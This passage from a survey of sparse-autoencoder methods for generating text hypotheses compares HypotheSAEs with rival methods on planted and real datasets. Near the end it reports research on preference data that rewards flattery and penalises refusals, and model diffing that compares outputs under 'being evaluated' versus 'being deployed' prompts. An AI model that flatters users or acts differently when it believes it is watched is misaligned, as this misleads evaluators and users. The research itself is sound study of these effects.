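Movva and colleagues also fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the hypotheses together, and report its AUC. A hypothesis that predicts the outcome can raise this AUC even if it doesn't match any planted topic.

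### HypotheSAEs against three alternatives

HypoGeniC, which asks a language model for hypotheses directly, is one of the three rival methods. BERTopic groups texts with similar embeddings into clusters, and a language model names the clusters that predict the outcome. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome through a narrow layer, has a language model name the neurons in that layer, and keeps the names that improve the prediction. The four methods scored as follows:

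| Dataset and measure | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-5, F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wiki-5, surface similarity | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wiki-5, AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wiki-15, F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Wiki-15, surface similarity | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Wiki-15, AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills, F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
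| Bills, surface similarity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bills, AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs has the best score on eight of the nine measures. BERTopic wins the ninth, surface similarity on Bills, by 0.88 to 0.78.

BERTopic is the most important comparison because it was designed to find topics. On Wiki-5, more than one of its five hypotheses was about state highways and none was about battles. The abstract of the HypotheSAEs paper reports an F1 advantage of at least 0.06 for the SAE, but that is an average over the three datasets, and on Bills the gap is only 0.02. Bills has only five pairs, so raising one hypothesis's F1 by 0.1 would raise the mean by 0.02. The SAE's lead over clustering looks real on Wiki, but without error bars, the lead on Bills could easily be luck.

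The two methods that rely more heavily on language models, NLParam and HypoGeniC, did much worse. On Wiki-5, three of NLParam's five hypotheses and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any planted topic. The test's design probably hurts HypoGeniC in particular. Simpsons episodes, hurricanes and battles have nothing in common except their label of 1, so a language model that reads a few examples at a time will struggle to explain the label. HypoGeniC also proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, its default, while HypotheSAEs wrote its labels with the stronger GPT-4o.

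HypotheSAEs also had an advantage in setting the breadth of its labels. By default, Movva and colleagues show the labelling model texts from the top tenth of a latent's activations. On Wiki this made labels too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that fires on European leaders in general, so they drew examples from the top fifth on Wiki and the top half on Bills. They chose the Wiki range to make labels about as broad as the dataset's topics. A researcher with real data might also know how broad a label should be, but here that information came from the topics the method was meant to recover. They tuned the comparable setting for BERTopic, its minimum cluster size, on how well the clusters predicted the outcome.

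### Hypotheses that are too narrow or too broad

These are the five hypotheses that HypotheSAEs returned on Wiki-5:

| Planted topic | Hypothesis | F1 | Surface similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpsons episodes | is about episodes of The Simpsons | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Roads in the northeastern US | is about a New York State Route | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | is about hurricanes or tropical storms | 0.52 | 1.0 |
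| People in music, such as performers and composers | is about a rock band or a musical act | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Battles and conflicts since 1800 | is about a historical battle | 0.36 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis about roads is too narrow. If every article it covers is in the topic, an F1 of 0.71 means that it covers about 55 percent of the topic's articles. The hypothesis about battles is too broad because it leaves out the date. If it covers every battle since 1800, only about 22 percent of the articles it covers are in the topic.

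Movva and colleagues count the hurricane hypothesis as an exact match, and GPT-4o gave it full marks. But it leaves out the Atlantic, and by the same arithmetic as for battles, only about a third of the articles it covers may belong to the topic. F1 penalizes an overly broad hypothesis more than surface similarity does. For a researcher who wants to know what drives an outcome, the difference between Atlantic storms and all storms could be the main finding.

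### Known tones and film genres

Jiang and colleagues ran two similar tests of dataset diffing. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, such as casual or organized, and they used the SAE to compare each rewritten set with the originals. In the second, they compared film descriptions from one genre with 500 random descriptions from outside it. GPT-5 rated the similarity between the true tone or genre and the labels of the five latents with the largest differences in frequency. The average rating was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres.

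Some matches are very good, such as the top latent for the casual tone, which was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". The top latent for "organized" was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content" and scored 0.5. A reader could perhaps infer the true difference from that label, but would more likely conclude that the texts were about teaching. The top latent for "imaginative" was about groups gathering to share stories, and it scored 0. For the romance genre, the top latent was "Will they/won't they writing tropes", which also scored only 0.5, although most people would recognize the genre from it.

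These averages can't be compared with the 0.70 that HypotheSAEs got on Wiki-5, because Jiang and colleagues edited the rating prompt to be more lenient. One worked example pairs "sports" with "sports team recruiting new members", which is labeled as related in the original prompt and as a full match in the edited one. The score also depends only on the closest of the five latents, so the SAE gets five attempts.

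As a simple baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 both datasets and one attempt to describe the main difference in a sentence. It scored 0.90 on genres, well ahead of the SAE, and 0.78 on tones, level with the SAE. These tests therefore show that SAEs can find large differences, but not that SAEs are needed to find them. A change of tone affects every response in the set, so a language model can detect it from a handful of them.

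### Ten texts in a thousand

Rare patterns should suit SAEs better. Jiang and colleagues tested this by planting ten texts among 990 from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. A language model wrote the planted texts, each combining features that seldom occur together. One kind was Croatian text full of emojis. Another explained the rules of baseball in slang. The third gave conservative opinions about economics in an academic style, which counted as two patterns, economics with academic style and economics with conservative politics.

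The method looks for pairs of latents that fire in the same documents more often than chance would predict. It measures this with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). Let $P(i)$ be the share of documents in which latent $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ the share in which both latents fire. Then

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

The fraction inside the upper logarithm compares how often the latents fire together with how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by $-\log P(i,j)$ scales the result to between −1 and 1. It is −1 for latents that never fire together, 0 for independent latents, and 1 for latents that only ever fire together.

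Suppose a latent for Slavic languages fires in 12 of the 1,000 documents, a latent for emojis fires in 15, and both fire in 10. If they were independent, they would fire together in 0.18 documents on average, so they coincide about 56 times as often as expected by chance. Their NPMI is $\log 55.6 / \log 100 \approx 0.87$. Two latents that each fire in half of the documents and coincide in 400 have an NPMI of only 0.51. NPMI can therefore rank a pattern found in 1% of a dataset above one found in 40%.

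The same property makes NPMI unstable for very rare latents. Two latents that each fire in only one document get the maximum score of 1 if it is the same document. The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, so many high scores will be coincidences. Others will reflect obvious associations, such as "dog" and "pet". To remove the obvious pairs, Jiang and colleagues keep only those whose labels have dissimilar embeddings.

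Pairs related to each planted pattern survived, including when the texts were planted in a larger set of 10,000. Lists of keywords determined which pairs counted as related. For example, a label that mentioned Russian could stand in for Croatian, and "valley girl" counted as slang. Other pairs survived too, though the share of related ones rose with the number of planted texts. A researcher would still have to read through the candidates and recognize the interesting ones.

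As a baseline, a language model read all 1,000 texts at once and listed up to ten correlations. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the texts ten times, and the model caught a planted pattern in some orders but missed it in others. Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, because they had set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output at each step. They didn't test the cause. The model probably can't attend equally well to a thousand texts in one prompt, so the connections it finds depend on where the texts appear. More common patterns could also fill the ten places on its list. An SAE reads each text separately and then counts features across the texts, so their order doesn't affect the counts.

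The language model read the larger dataset in ten batches of 1,000, and the table shows the number of batches in which it found each pattern.

| Planted pattern | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian with emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball with slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics with academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics with conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

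With 20 planted texts, each of the ten batches contained two on average, which is very little evidence for detecting a correlation. The SAE's counts covered all 10,000 texts together, which is probably its clearest advantage in any of these tests. With 50 or more planted texts, though, the language model found each of the four patterns in at least one batch, so the ten lists combined would have included all four among up to 100 proposals.

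That isn't obviously worse than finding them somewhere in a list of latent pairs. The scoring is uneven because the SAE could propose many pairs, while the language model could propose only ten per batch. Jiang and colleagues also relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025. Current models may well read long inputs more reliably.

### Images with a missing object

In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) built a version of this test for images. They start with photographs that share an object, such as a dog, and split them into two sets. One set includes some dogs with surfboards but none with motorcycles, and the other includes some with motorcycles but none with surfboards. Both sets also contain many dogs with neither. The method has to identify "surfboard" and "motorcycle", which may appear in as few as 5 percent of the images.

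Their SAE reads embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For each latent, they compare the distributions of activations in the two sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They label each latent with the five words, out of 20,000 common English ones, whose CLIP embeddings lie closest to its direction, instead of having a language model write the labels. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the true word and the closest label word from the top five latents.

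On 90 pairs of image sets, the SAE averaged 0.548. VisDiff, an earlier method that captions a random sample of images and asks a language model for the differences, averaged 0.298. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the missing object became rarer, which makes sense because its sample may not include the object. The SAE showed almost no such trend.

Choosing better images closes about two thirds of this gap without an SAE. Flora and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, captioned only the ten most distinctive images from each, and asked a language model to describe the differences. This method averaged 0.468. The classifier also found some objects that the SAE had no latent for. Combining three candidates from the SAE with two from the classifier scored highest, at 0.678.

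They then scaled the test up to ImageNet, which has over a million labelled images. They removed a different class from each half, sometimes only about 1 percent of the data. The SAE's average similarity was 0.41. Their examples of success include "Builder" for a missing class of buildings and "Armor" for protective coverings, which would give a researcher a clue but hardly a finished hypothesis.

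### Findings outside the answer key

In one of the image tests, the planted difference was between dogs with horses and dogs with computers, and the SAE proposed "Pasture". This difference is probably real, since horses are often in pastures and computers are not. It got a similarity of 0.58 because pastures weren't in the answer key. Flora and colleagues therefore consider their scores conservative. But every method loses credit this way, and nobody knows which loses the most. The AUC that Movva and colleagues report partly fixes this, because it goes up for any pattern that predicts the outcome. However, the planted topics define their outcome, so a pattern unrelated to those topics can't raise the AUC.

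The choice of patterns limits the tests more seriously. Wiki-5 plants the five largest of 69 subcategories, which gives an SAE hundreds of examples of each. Somebody had also described every planted pattern beforehand, as any test with known answers requires. The injected texts were rare, but a language model wrote them to order, so they may have stood out from the Pile in ways unrelated to emojis or slang.

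HypoBench (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark for hypothesis generation, with 194 datasets according to another benchmark paper, *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026). No SAE method has a confirmed score on HypoBench, so the evidence that SAEs recover planted patterns in text still comes from the few datasets described here.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) deals with unplanted findings more directly. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, starts from a real data table and replaces the process behind it with a simulation in which the evaluator knows every cause and effect. The evaluator can then check a claim against the simulation even if nobody planted that exact claim. A hypothesis that names the right variables can still fail if it gets the effect's direction, size or conditions wrong. Some of the planted effects, such as a trend that reverses once the data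 are split into groups, are also harder to spot than a topic. But OpenHypBench uses tables instead of text, and a text version would require a simulator that can write documents whose properties are all known.

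## Predicting measured outcomes in held-out data

Real datasets rarely come with a list of planted patterns, but many include a measured outcome, such as clicks, star ratings or a speaker's party. Researchers can test whether the text property described in a hypothesis predicts that outcome in held-out texts, which were not used to produce the hypothesis. If it does, the hypothesis is correct in the limited sense that the property and the outcome are correlated in new texts of the same kind.

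### From a predictive latent to a predictive label

HypotheSAEs selects latents but reports labels. The inequality that Movva and colleagues prove limits how far the separation score $S$, the gap in the average outcome between texts with and without something, can change when a label replaces a latent. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the limit is the label's infidelity $\delta$:

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \leq \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{p}$$

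Here $p$ is the share of texts on which the latent doesn't fire or the share that lack the labelled property, whichever is smaller. Movva and colleagues call this result a "triangle inequality". The name fits the idea that if a label is close to a latent and the latent is close to the outcome, the label can't be far from the outcome.

To see why it holds, compare the texts that the label covers with the texts that the latent fires on. The two groups overlap, and only the texts outside the overlap can make their average outcomes differ. Write $P$ for precision, $R$ for recall, and $y$ for the average outcome in each subgroup:

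$$E[Y \mid \hat Z = 1] - E[Y \mid Z = 1] = (P - R)\,y_{\text{both}} + (1-P)\,y_{\text{label only}} - (1-R)\,y_{\text{latent only}}$$

Every $y$ lies between 0 and 1, so the difference can't exceed the larger of $1-P$ and $1-R$. The same mismatched texts also affect the averages for texts without the property. Those groups are usually much bigger, so their averages move less, by at most $(1-p)/p$ times as much. Adding the two limits gives $\delta$.

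Suppose a latent fires on 600 of 10,000 texts, and its label applies to 480 of those and to 53 others. Recall is 0.8, precision is 0.9, and the latent is silent on 94 percent of the texts. If the latent's separation score is 0.30, then

$$S(\hat Z) \geq 0.30 - \frac{0.2}{0.94} \approx 0.09$$

A label that most people would call accurate could therefore lose more than two thirds of the gap, although this is very unlikely. Suppose 180 of the 600 texts, and no others, have the outcome. If those 180 are spread evenly, 144 of them fall under the label, and the label's gap is about 0.27. The gap falls to 0.10 only if all 120 texts that the label misses have the outcome. The bound is loose because it has to cover that case.

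### Headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on three real datasets, against the same three rivals as in the planted tests.

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The researchers paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each experiment, and the task is to predict which had the higher rate. They used 8,800 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, with 4,400 held out. For Yelp, the outcome is a restaurant review's rating from one to five stars, with 200,000 reviews for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 held out. For Congress, the outcome is the speaker's party. The researchers split speeches from 2005 to 2007 into ten-sentence excerpts, with 114,000 for training, 16,000 for validation and 12,000 held out.

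The researchers also made sure that no headline appeared in both the training and the held-out data, because Upworthy had reused some headlines in several experiments. They kept all the excerpts from each speech in the same set.

Each method returned 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts had the property each hypothesis described, and a regression predicted the outcome from all 20 sets of marks together. A hypothesis succeeds if its coefficient differs significantly from zero. Twenty useless hypotheses would produce one false success on average at the usual threshold of 0.05, so Movva and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.0025. The correction doesn't need to count the thousands of latents in the dictionary, because the method searched those using different texts.

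| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, significant of 20 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Headlines, AUC | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Yelp, significant of 20 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Yelp, R² | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Congress, significant of 20 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Congress, AUC | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| **Significant of 60** | **45** | **23** | **24** | **20** |

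(R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the hypotheses account for.)

The headlines dataset gives the best evidence for the SAE because every method had the full training set. On Yelp and Congress, NLParam and HypoGeniC used random samples of at most 20,000 texts because they are expensive to run. On headlines, HypotheSAEs produced three times as many significant hypotheses as the runner-up, though its lead in AUC was much smaller, at 0.69 against 0.66.

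No single hypothesis about headlines predicts much. The best, from BERTopic, has an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The hypothesis about headlines that mention photographs or other images has the largest gap, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51, presumably because few headlines mention them.

### What a count of significant hypotheses measures

A regression on all 20 hypotheses at once gives little credit to one that merely repeats another, but some overlap remains. Six of the fifteen significant hypotheses that HypotheSAEs found on Yelp are about poor service or badly behaved staff. One is that the review "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management", and another is that it "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff". With 10,000 reviews, even a slight difference between two such hypotheses can be enough for both to be significant.

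Significance depends heavily on sample size. Take a property found in 5 percent of texts, and an outcome that divides the texts evenly. Ignoring the other hypotheses in the regression, the standard error of the gap is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of texts with and without the property. To pass the threshold of 0.0025, the gap has to be about three times this. With 12,000 held-out texts a gap of 0.06 is enough, while with 1,000 it takes 0.22. A gap of 0.15 would thus count as a discovery in the larger sample and as nothing in the smaller one.

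Some of the significant hypotheses are very weak on their own. In the Congress dataset, speeches that discuss economic growth are only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican. On Yelp, reviews that match NLParam's hypothesis "comments on portion size" differ from other reviews by an average of 0.02 stars. Such a hypothesis may matter more once the regression accounts for the others, but the count of significant hypotheses doesn't show whether it does. The count is a fair way to compare methods on the same held-out texts, but a poor way to compare results across datasets.

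### Where the prediction is lost, and what it costs

Movva and colleagues also measured how well they could predict the outcome at each stage, using first the original embeddings, then the full set of latents, then the 20 selected latents, and finally the labels of those 20 latents. Predictive performance dropped most at a different stage in each dataset.

On headlines, AUC was 0.08 lower with the SAE's code than with the embeddings, so the SAE discarded information that mattered for prediction. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train one. On Yelp, the main loss came from replacing latents with labels, which lowered R² by 0.06. The labels may have been wrong, GPT-4o-mini may have applied them badly, or a yes-or-no annotation may carry less information than a graded activation. On Congress, the only loss came from keeping just 20 latents, which suggests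 that the speeches contain more than 20 patterns worth reporting.

The cost of the methods differs by much more than their accuracy. These are the figures for Congress, at OpenAI's prices in January 2025:

| Method | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18 | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one unchecked label per latent | 8 | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 3 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 575 | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 905 | $69.92 |

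NLParam and HypoGeniC are slow because they have a language model check candidate hypotheses against every training text, whereas the language-model costs of HypotheSAEs don't grow with the size of the dataset. Falling prices make this difference in cost less important, but it would still matter to a researcher with millions of texts.

The second row of the table fits a bit poorly with the theory, which treats the match between label and latent as very important. For this row, the researchers wrote one label per latent and didn't measure its fidelity. Fourteen of the 20 hypotheses were significant, compared with fifteen when they did measure it, and the AUC was the same to two decimal places. They tried this only on the Congress data, where the labels were unusually good anyway.

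### Predicting a rating by restating it

HypoGeniC has the highest R² on Yelp, 0.78 compared with 0.76 for HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC's two most predictive hypotheses are both about disappointment with the overall experience, which only restates a low rating. Each alone accounts for 67 percent of the variation in ratings.

In HypotheSAEs, reviews that mention food poisoning average 2.3 stars lower than the rest, but this hypothesis accounts for only 2 percent of the variation in ratings because few reviews mention food poisoning. Scoring hypotheses by overall prediction therefore favours broad statements that apply to many texts over narrow but informative ones. Movva and colleagues count significant hypotheses partly for this reason. A longer list of distinct predictors gives a researcher more chances to find a useful one.

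HypotheSAEs also produces unsurprising hypotheses. Its best predictor on Yelp, with an R² of 0.61, is that a review "mentions dissatisfaction or criticism of service, staff, or management". Another significant hypothesis is that the review mentions mediocre food or a mediocre experience. These are somewhat more specific than HypoGeniC's hypotheses.

### A less favourable comparison

By contrast, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, found that HypotheSAEs had lower accuracy than HypoGeniC on eight of the ten main test sets, with GPT-4o making the predictions. The two methods tied on one, and HypotheSAEs was more accurate on speeches in Congress, at 73.9 percent to 72.6 percent. Five of the ten prediction tasks come from HypoBench, using its datasets with real outcomes instead of planted patterns. The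 others include persuasive tweets and memorable images, as well as the speeches in Congress.

GPT-4o was also more accurate than HypotheSAEs on eight of the ten when it predicted outcomes directly from the text, without any hypotheses. On news headlines, it scored 68.2 percent, compared with 61.9 percent for HypotheSAEs.

These accuracies are less direct evidence about the hypotheses than the regressions are. For each older method, Sengupta and colleagues reported the better result from two procedures. One was a regression on the hypotheses. In the other, a language model made predictions from the text and the most relevant hypotheses, so it could also use what it had learned in training about lies or clickbait. Sengupta and colleagues were also testing their own rival system, ExperiGen, which did better on nearly everything.

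Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. The HypoBench tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples each, which is very little for training an SAE, while Congress, by far the largest of the ten datasets, has 40,000. But HypotheSAEs also did worse than HypoGeniC on the tweets, with 5,000 training pairs, and on the images, with 8,000. The headline dataset, on which HypotheSAEs did very well in its own paper, has close to 8,000 pairs too. The claim that SAEs give more predictive hypotheses than direct prompting is therefore well supported only for large text datasets, and even there the evidence comes from only a few datasets.

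### Unanimous consent

On the Congress data, the HypotheSAEs hypothesis most strongly associated with Republicans is that the speech "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'". It has a gap of 0.30 and easily passed the held-out test. Members use this stock phrase to move routine business along, and there is no obvious reason why Republicans would use it more than Democrats.

Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase predicted party because members of the majority party use it most, and 95 percent of the speeches in their version of the data come from sessions with a Republican majority. Once they controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted party, and under Democratic majorities the effect reversed. Testing on held-out speeches couldn't have revealed this because they came from the same sessions as the training speeches, but testing on speeches from a Congress with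 a different majority could have.

Random splits protect against patterns that arose by chance in the training texts, but any bias in how the data was collected affects both halves equally. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* cites an older example, in which talk of national parks predicted a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. Researchers can control for a variable such as the session or the state if they think of it. The paper says that its method for doing this can't identify which variables matter, and that controlling for them doesn't make a hypothesis causal.

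ExperiGen uses one language-model agent to propose a hypothesis and another to test it, look for confounders and send back the results, so the two can revise or drop it. Data scientists reviewing hypotheses for Sengupta and colleagues rejected fewer than 5 percent of ExperiGen's, compared with 20 to 25 percent of those the earlier methods had accepted. Researchers could put an SAE's hypotheses through the same process.

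The headlines are a better starting point for causal claims because Upworthy assigned them to visitors at random. If two headlines' clicks differ by more than chance would produce, the headlines caused the difference. But Upworthy did not randomize the headlines' properties, and the regression can adjust only for the nineteen other hypotheses on the list.

Testing whether a property causes an outcome requires changing the property and measuring what happens. Sengupta and colleagues did this for one of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that visitors are more likely to fill in a web form if it is horizontally centred and has a soft shadow. A large consumer brand sent half its traffic to a page with that design. The new page got 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one. This result is strong evidence for the design as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of the centring from that of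 the shadow, and no SAE was involved.

### Novelty as added prediction

Movva and colleagues ran their novelty check, which adds earlier published findings to the regression, on two of the three datasets.

For the congressional speeches, the researchers started with 300 short phrases that a 2016 study by the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had listed as typical of Republicans or Democrats. A regression on how often each speech used these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs then generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding these 33 to the regression raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

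For headlines, the earlier work was a 2024 study by Batista and Ross, who used a language model to produce five hypotheses for marketing researchers. Those five alone gave an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant after the control.

The test shows that the new hypotheses contain information the old ones lack, either because somebody has found a new idea or because they have measured an old one better. For example, the 2016 list includes "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, and HypotheSAEs proposed "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". The second version is clearer because it specifies what Democrats were saying about the companies. It would probably also predict party better than a count of the phrase, but that would not establish that it is a discovery. The same applies to the hypothesis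 that a speaker who "criticizes Republican leadership or policies" is likely to be a Democrat, which is one of the strongest predictors on the list.

The result also depends on which earlier study is included in the regression. Several other groups had already analysed the Upworthy headlines and reported that negative words and emotionally intense words attract clicks. Movva and colleagues compare their hypotheses with these findings only qualitatively. They argue that theirs are more precise, for example because "surprised, shocked, or unprepared" is easier for a writer to act on than emotional intensity. That is reasonable, but it presents the result as a refinement of what the field knew. A regression against all the earlier findings together would be a harder test than one against five hypotheses.

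The reported gain may also be slightly too large, because the researchers appear to have used the same held-out texts to select the significant hypotheses and to measure how much they add. The main comparison is also uneven, since it compares fifteen new hypotheses with five old ones.

Another way to check whether a hypothesis is new is to search the literature. Sengupta and colleagues did this for ExperiGen and found no earlier peer-reviewed report for about 40 percent of its statistically significant hypotheses. The other 60 percent had presumably been published already, so a hypothesis can pass a statistical test without being new.

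### What people prefer in chatbot answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to the human preference data that developers use to train chatbots. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer a person preferred. Developers know that this data can teach a model bad habits, such as flattery, but they usually check only for habits they already suspect.

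The study covers seven public datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and upvotes on Reddit comments. HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices by recruited annotators. The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems, because people would probably choose between answers by correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture.

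They train a separate SAE for each dataset on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. Its latents can be negative, so the same latent can be positive when the first answer uses more emojis and negative when the second does. Each SAE has only 32 latents, with about four active per pair. Larger SAEs mostly added redundant latents and didn't predict people's choices any better. GPT-5 labels the latents, and a regression estimates how each one relates to those choices while holding the difference in length constant.

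This design separates the properties that vary between answers from the properties people prefer. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, the data can't show whether anyone likes formality. Developers can check for such gaps before they pay anyone to choose between answers.

The latents predict choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to predict the choices directly. On LMArena, the latents achieve 93 percent of the reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF they achieve only 30 percent, so they don't capture most of what predicts people's choices there.

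The researchers compared their SAE method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which shows a language model individual pairs, asks what principle might explain each choice, and clusters the replies. Each method supplied its top ten properties for each of five datasets. 43 of the SAE's 50 properties were significant predictors, against 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. When both methods' properties were in the same regression, 34 of the SAE's and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant. Inverse Constitutional AI had more significant properties in the joint regression on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF (8 against 4). It tended to find broad principles, such as answering directly, while the SAE found narrower ones.

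They also replaced the SAE with simpler ways of breaking up the embeddings, which did worse on this test. On average, 19.6 of the SAE's 32 latents got a label that tracked them significantly, compared with 12.7 for the individual embedding dimensions that varied most and 4.9 for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

Some of the properties they found are:

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
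|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's voters tend to vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer responses that refuse dangerous requests. Developers often mix such datasets in training, which may train a model toward conflicting behavior.

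Unlike in HypotheSAEs, the effects in this table come from the latents' activations, not from a judge who checked each answer for the property named in the label. The researchers kept a label only if a judge's markings correlated significantly with the latent over 300 pairs, but with that many pairs a correlation of about 0.18 would pass. The average correlation across all the SAEs' latents was 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the labels a starting point and advise people to read the examples.

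Some independent evidence supports the labels. In part of Community Alignment, annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one latent active for that pair. With four randomly chosen inactive latents, 33 percent matched, so many of the matches would have occurred by chance. Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 41 of 47 predictive properties as helpful.

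Annotators tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, but this correlation can mislead. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found answers that brought up sustainability in response to unrelated prompts, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject altogether.

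The finding about refusals was not entirely new, since other researchers had already seen that training on LMArena data makes models less safe, and a method that relies on prompting and clustering had also flagged many of its votes as unsafe. The SAE added a way to identify particular examples, which allowed an experiment. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs with the strongest activations on the refusal latent, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing gives 25, and its performance on other tasks didn't change noticeably. The experiment shows that those votes had been making the reward model less safe. It doesn't establish why people voted as they did, because a model can learn a pattern from their votes whether or not it was their reason.

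## Comparing two models' outputs without an answer key

Researchers comparing two real models have no list of the true differences, but they can give both models the same prompts, generate hypotheses from the answers, and have an LLM judge check each one. In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that SAEs find bigger differences this way than language models do, and at lower cost. Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) reported that an improved language-model method does about as well. Neel Nanda co-authored both papers.

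### Ten chatbots, a fine-tuned model and a line of instructions

To find what was distinctive about Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jiang and colleagues compared each with nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. They measured how much more often the model showed a property than whichever of the nine showed it most. They also compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B on another 1,000 chat prompts. In a third comparison, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems with no added opening line, with "[You are being evaluated]", and with "[You are being deployed in production]".

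The researchers built two baselines without an SAE. In both, a language model read the answers to one prompt at a time and listed how the target's answer differed. LLM-S summarised these lists in batches of 100 prompts and condensed the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. LLM-C embedded each listed difference, grouped the embeddings into ten clusters, and wrote one hypothesis per cluster from the five differences nearest its centre. The SAE method also returned at most ten hypotheses. The judge then read every response separately and decided whether it had each hypothesised property.

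The table shows the largest difference that each method found, in percentage points:

| Comparison | SAE | LLM-S | LLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 with nine other models | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with nine other models | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| "Deployed" line with no line | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
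| "Evaluated" line with no line | 23.4 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

Jiang and colleagues most emphasise their finding that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other nine models. One prompt, a riddle about eggs in a carton, ended by asking how many eggs had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket, answered it under several readings, and asked for more context in case none of them was right.

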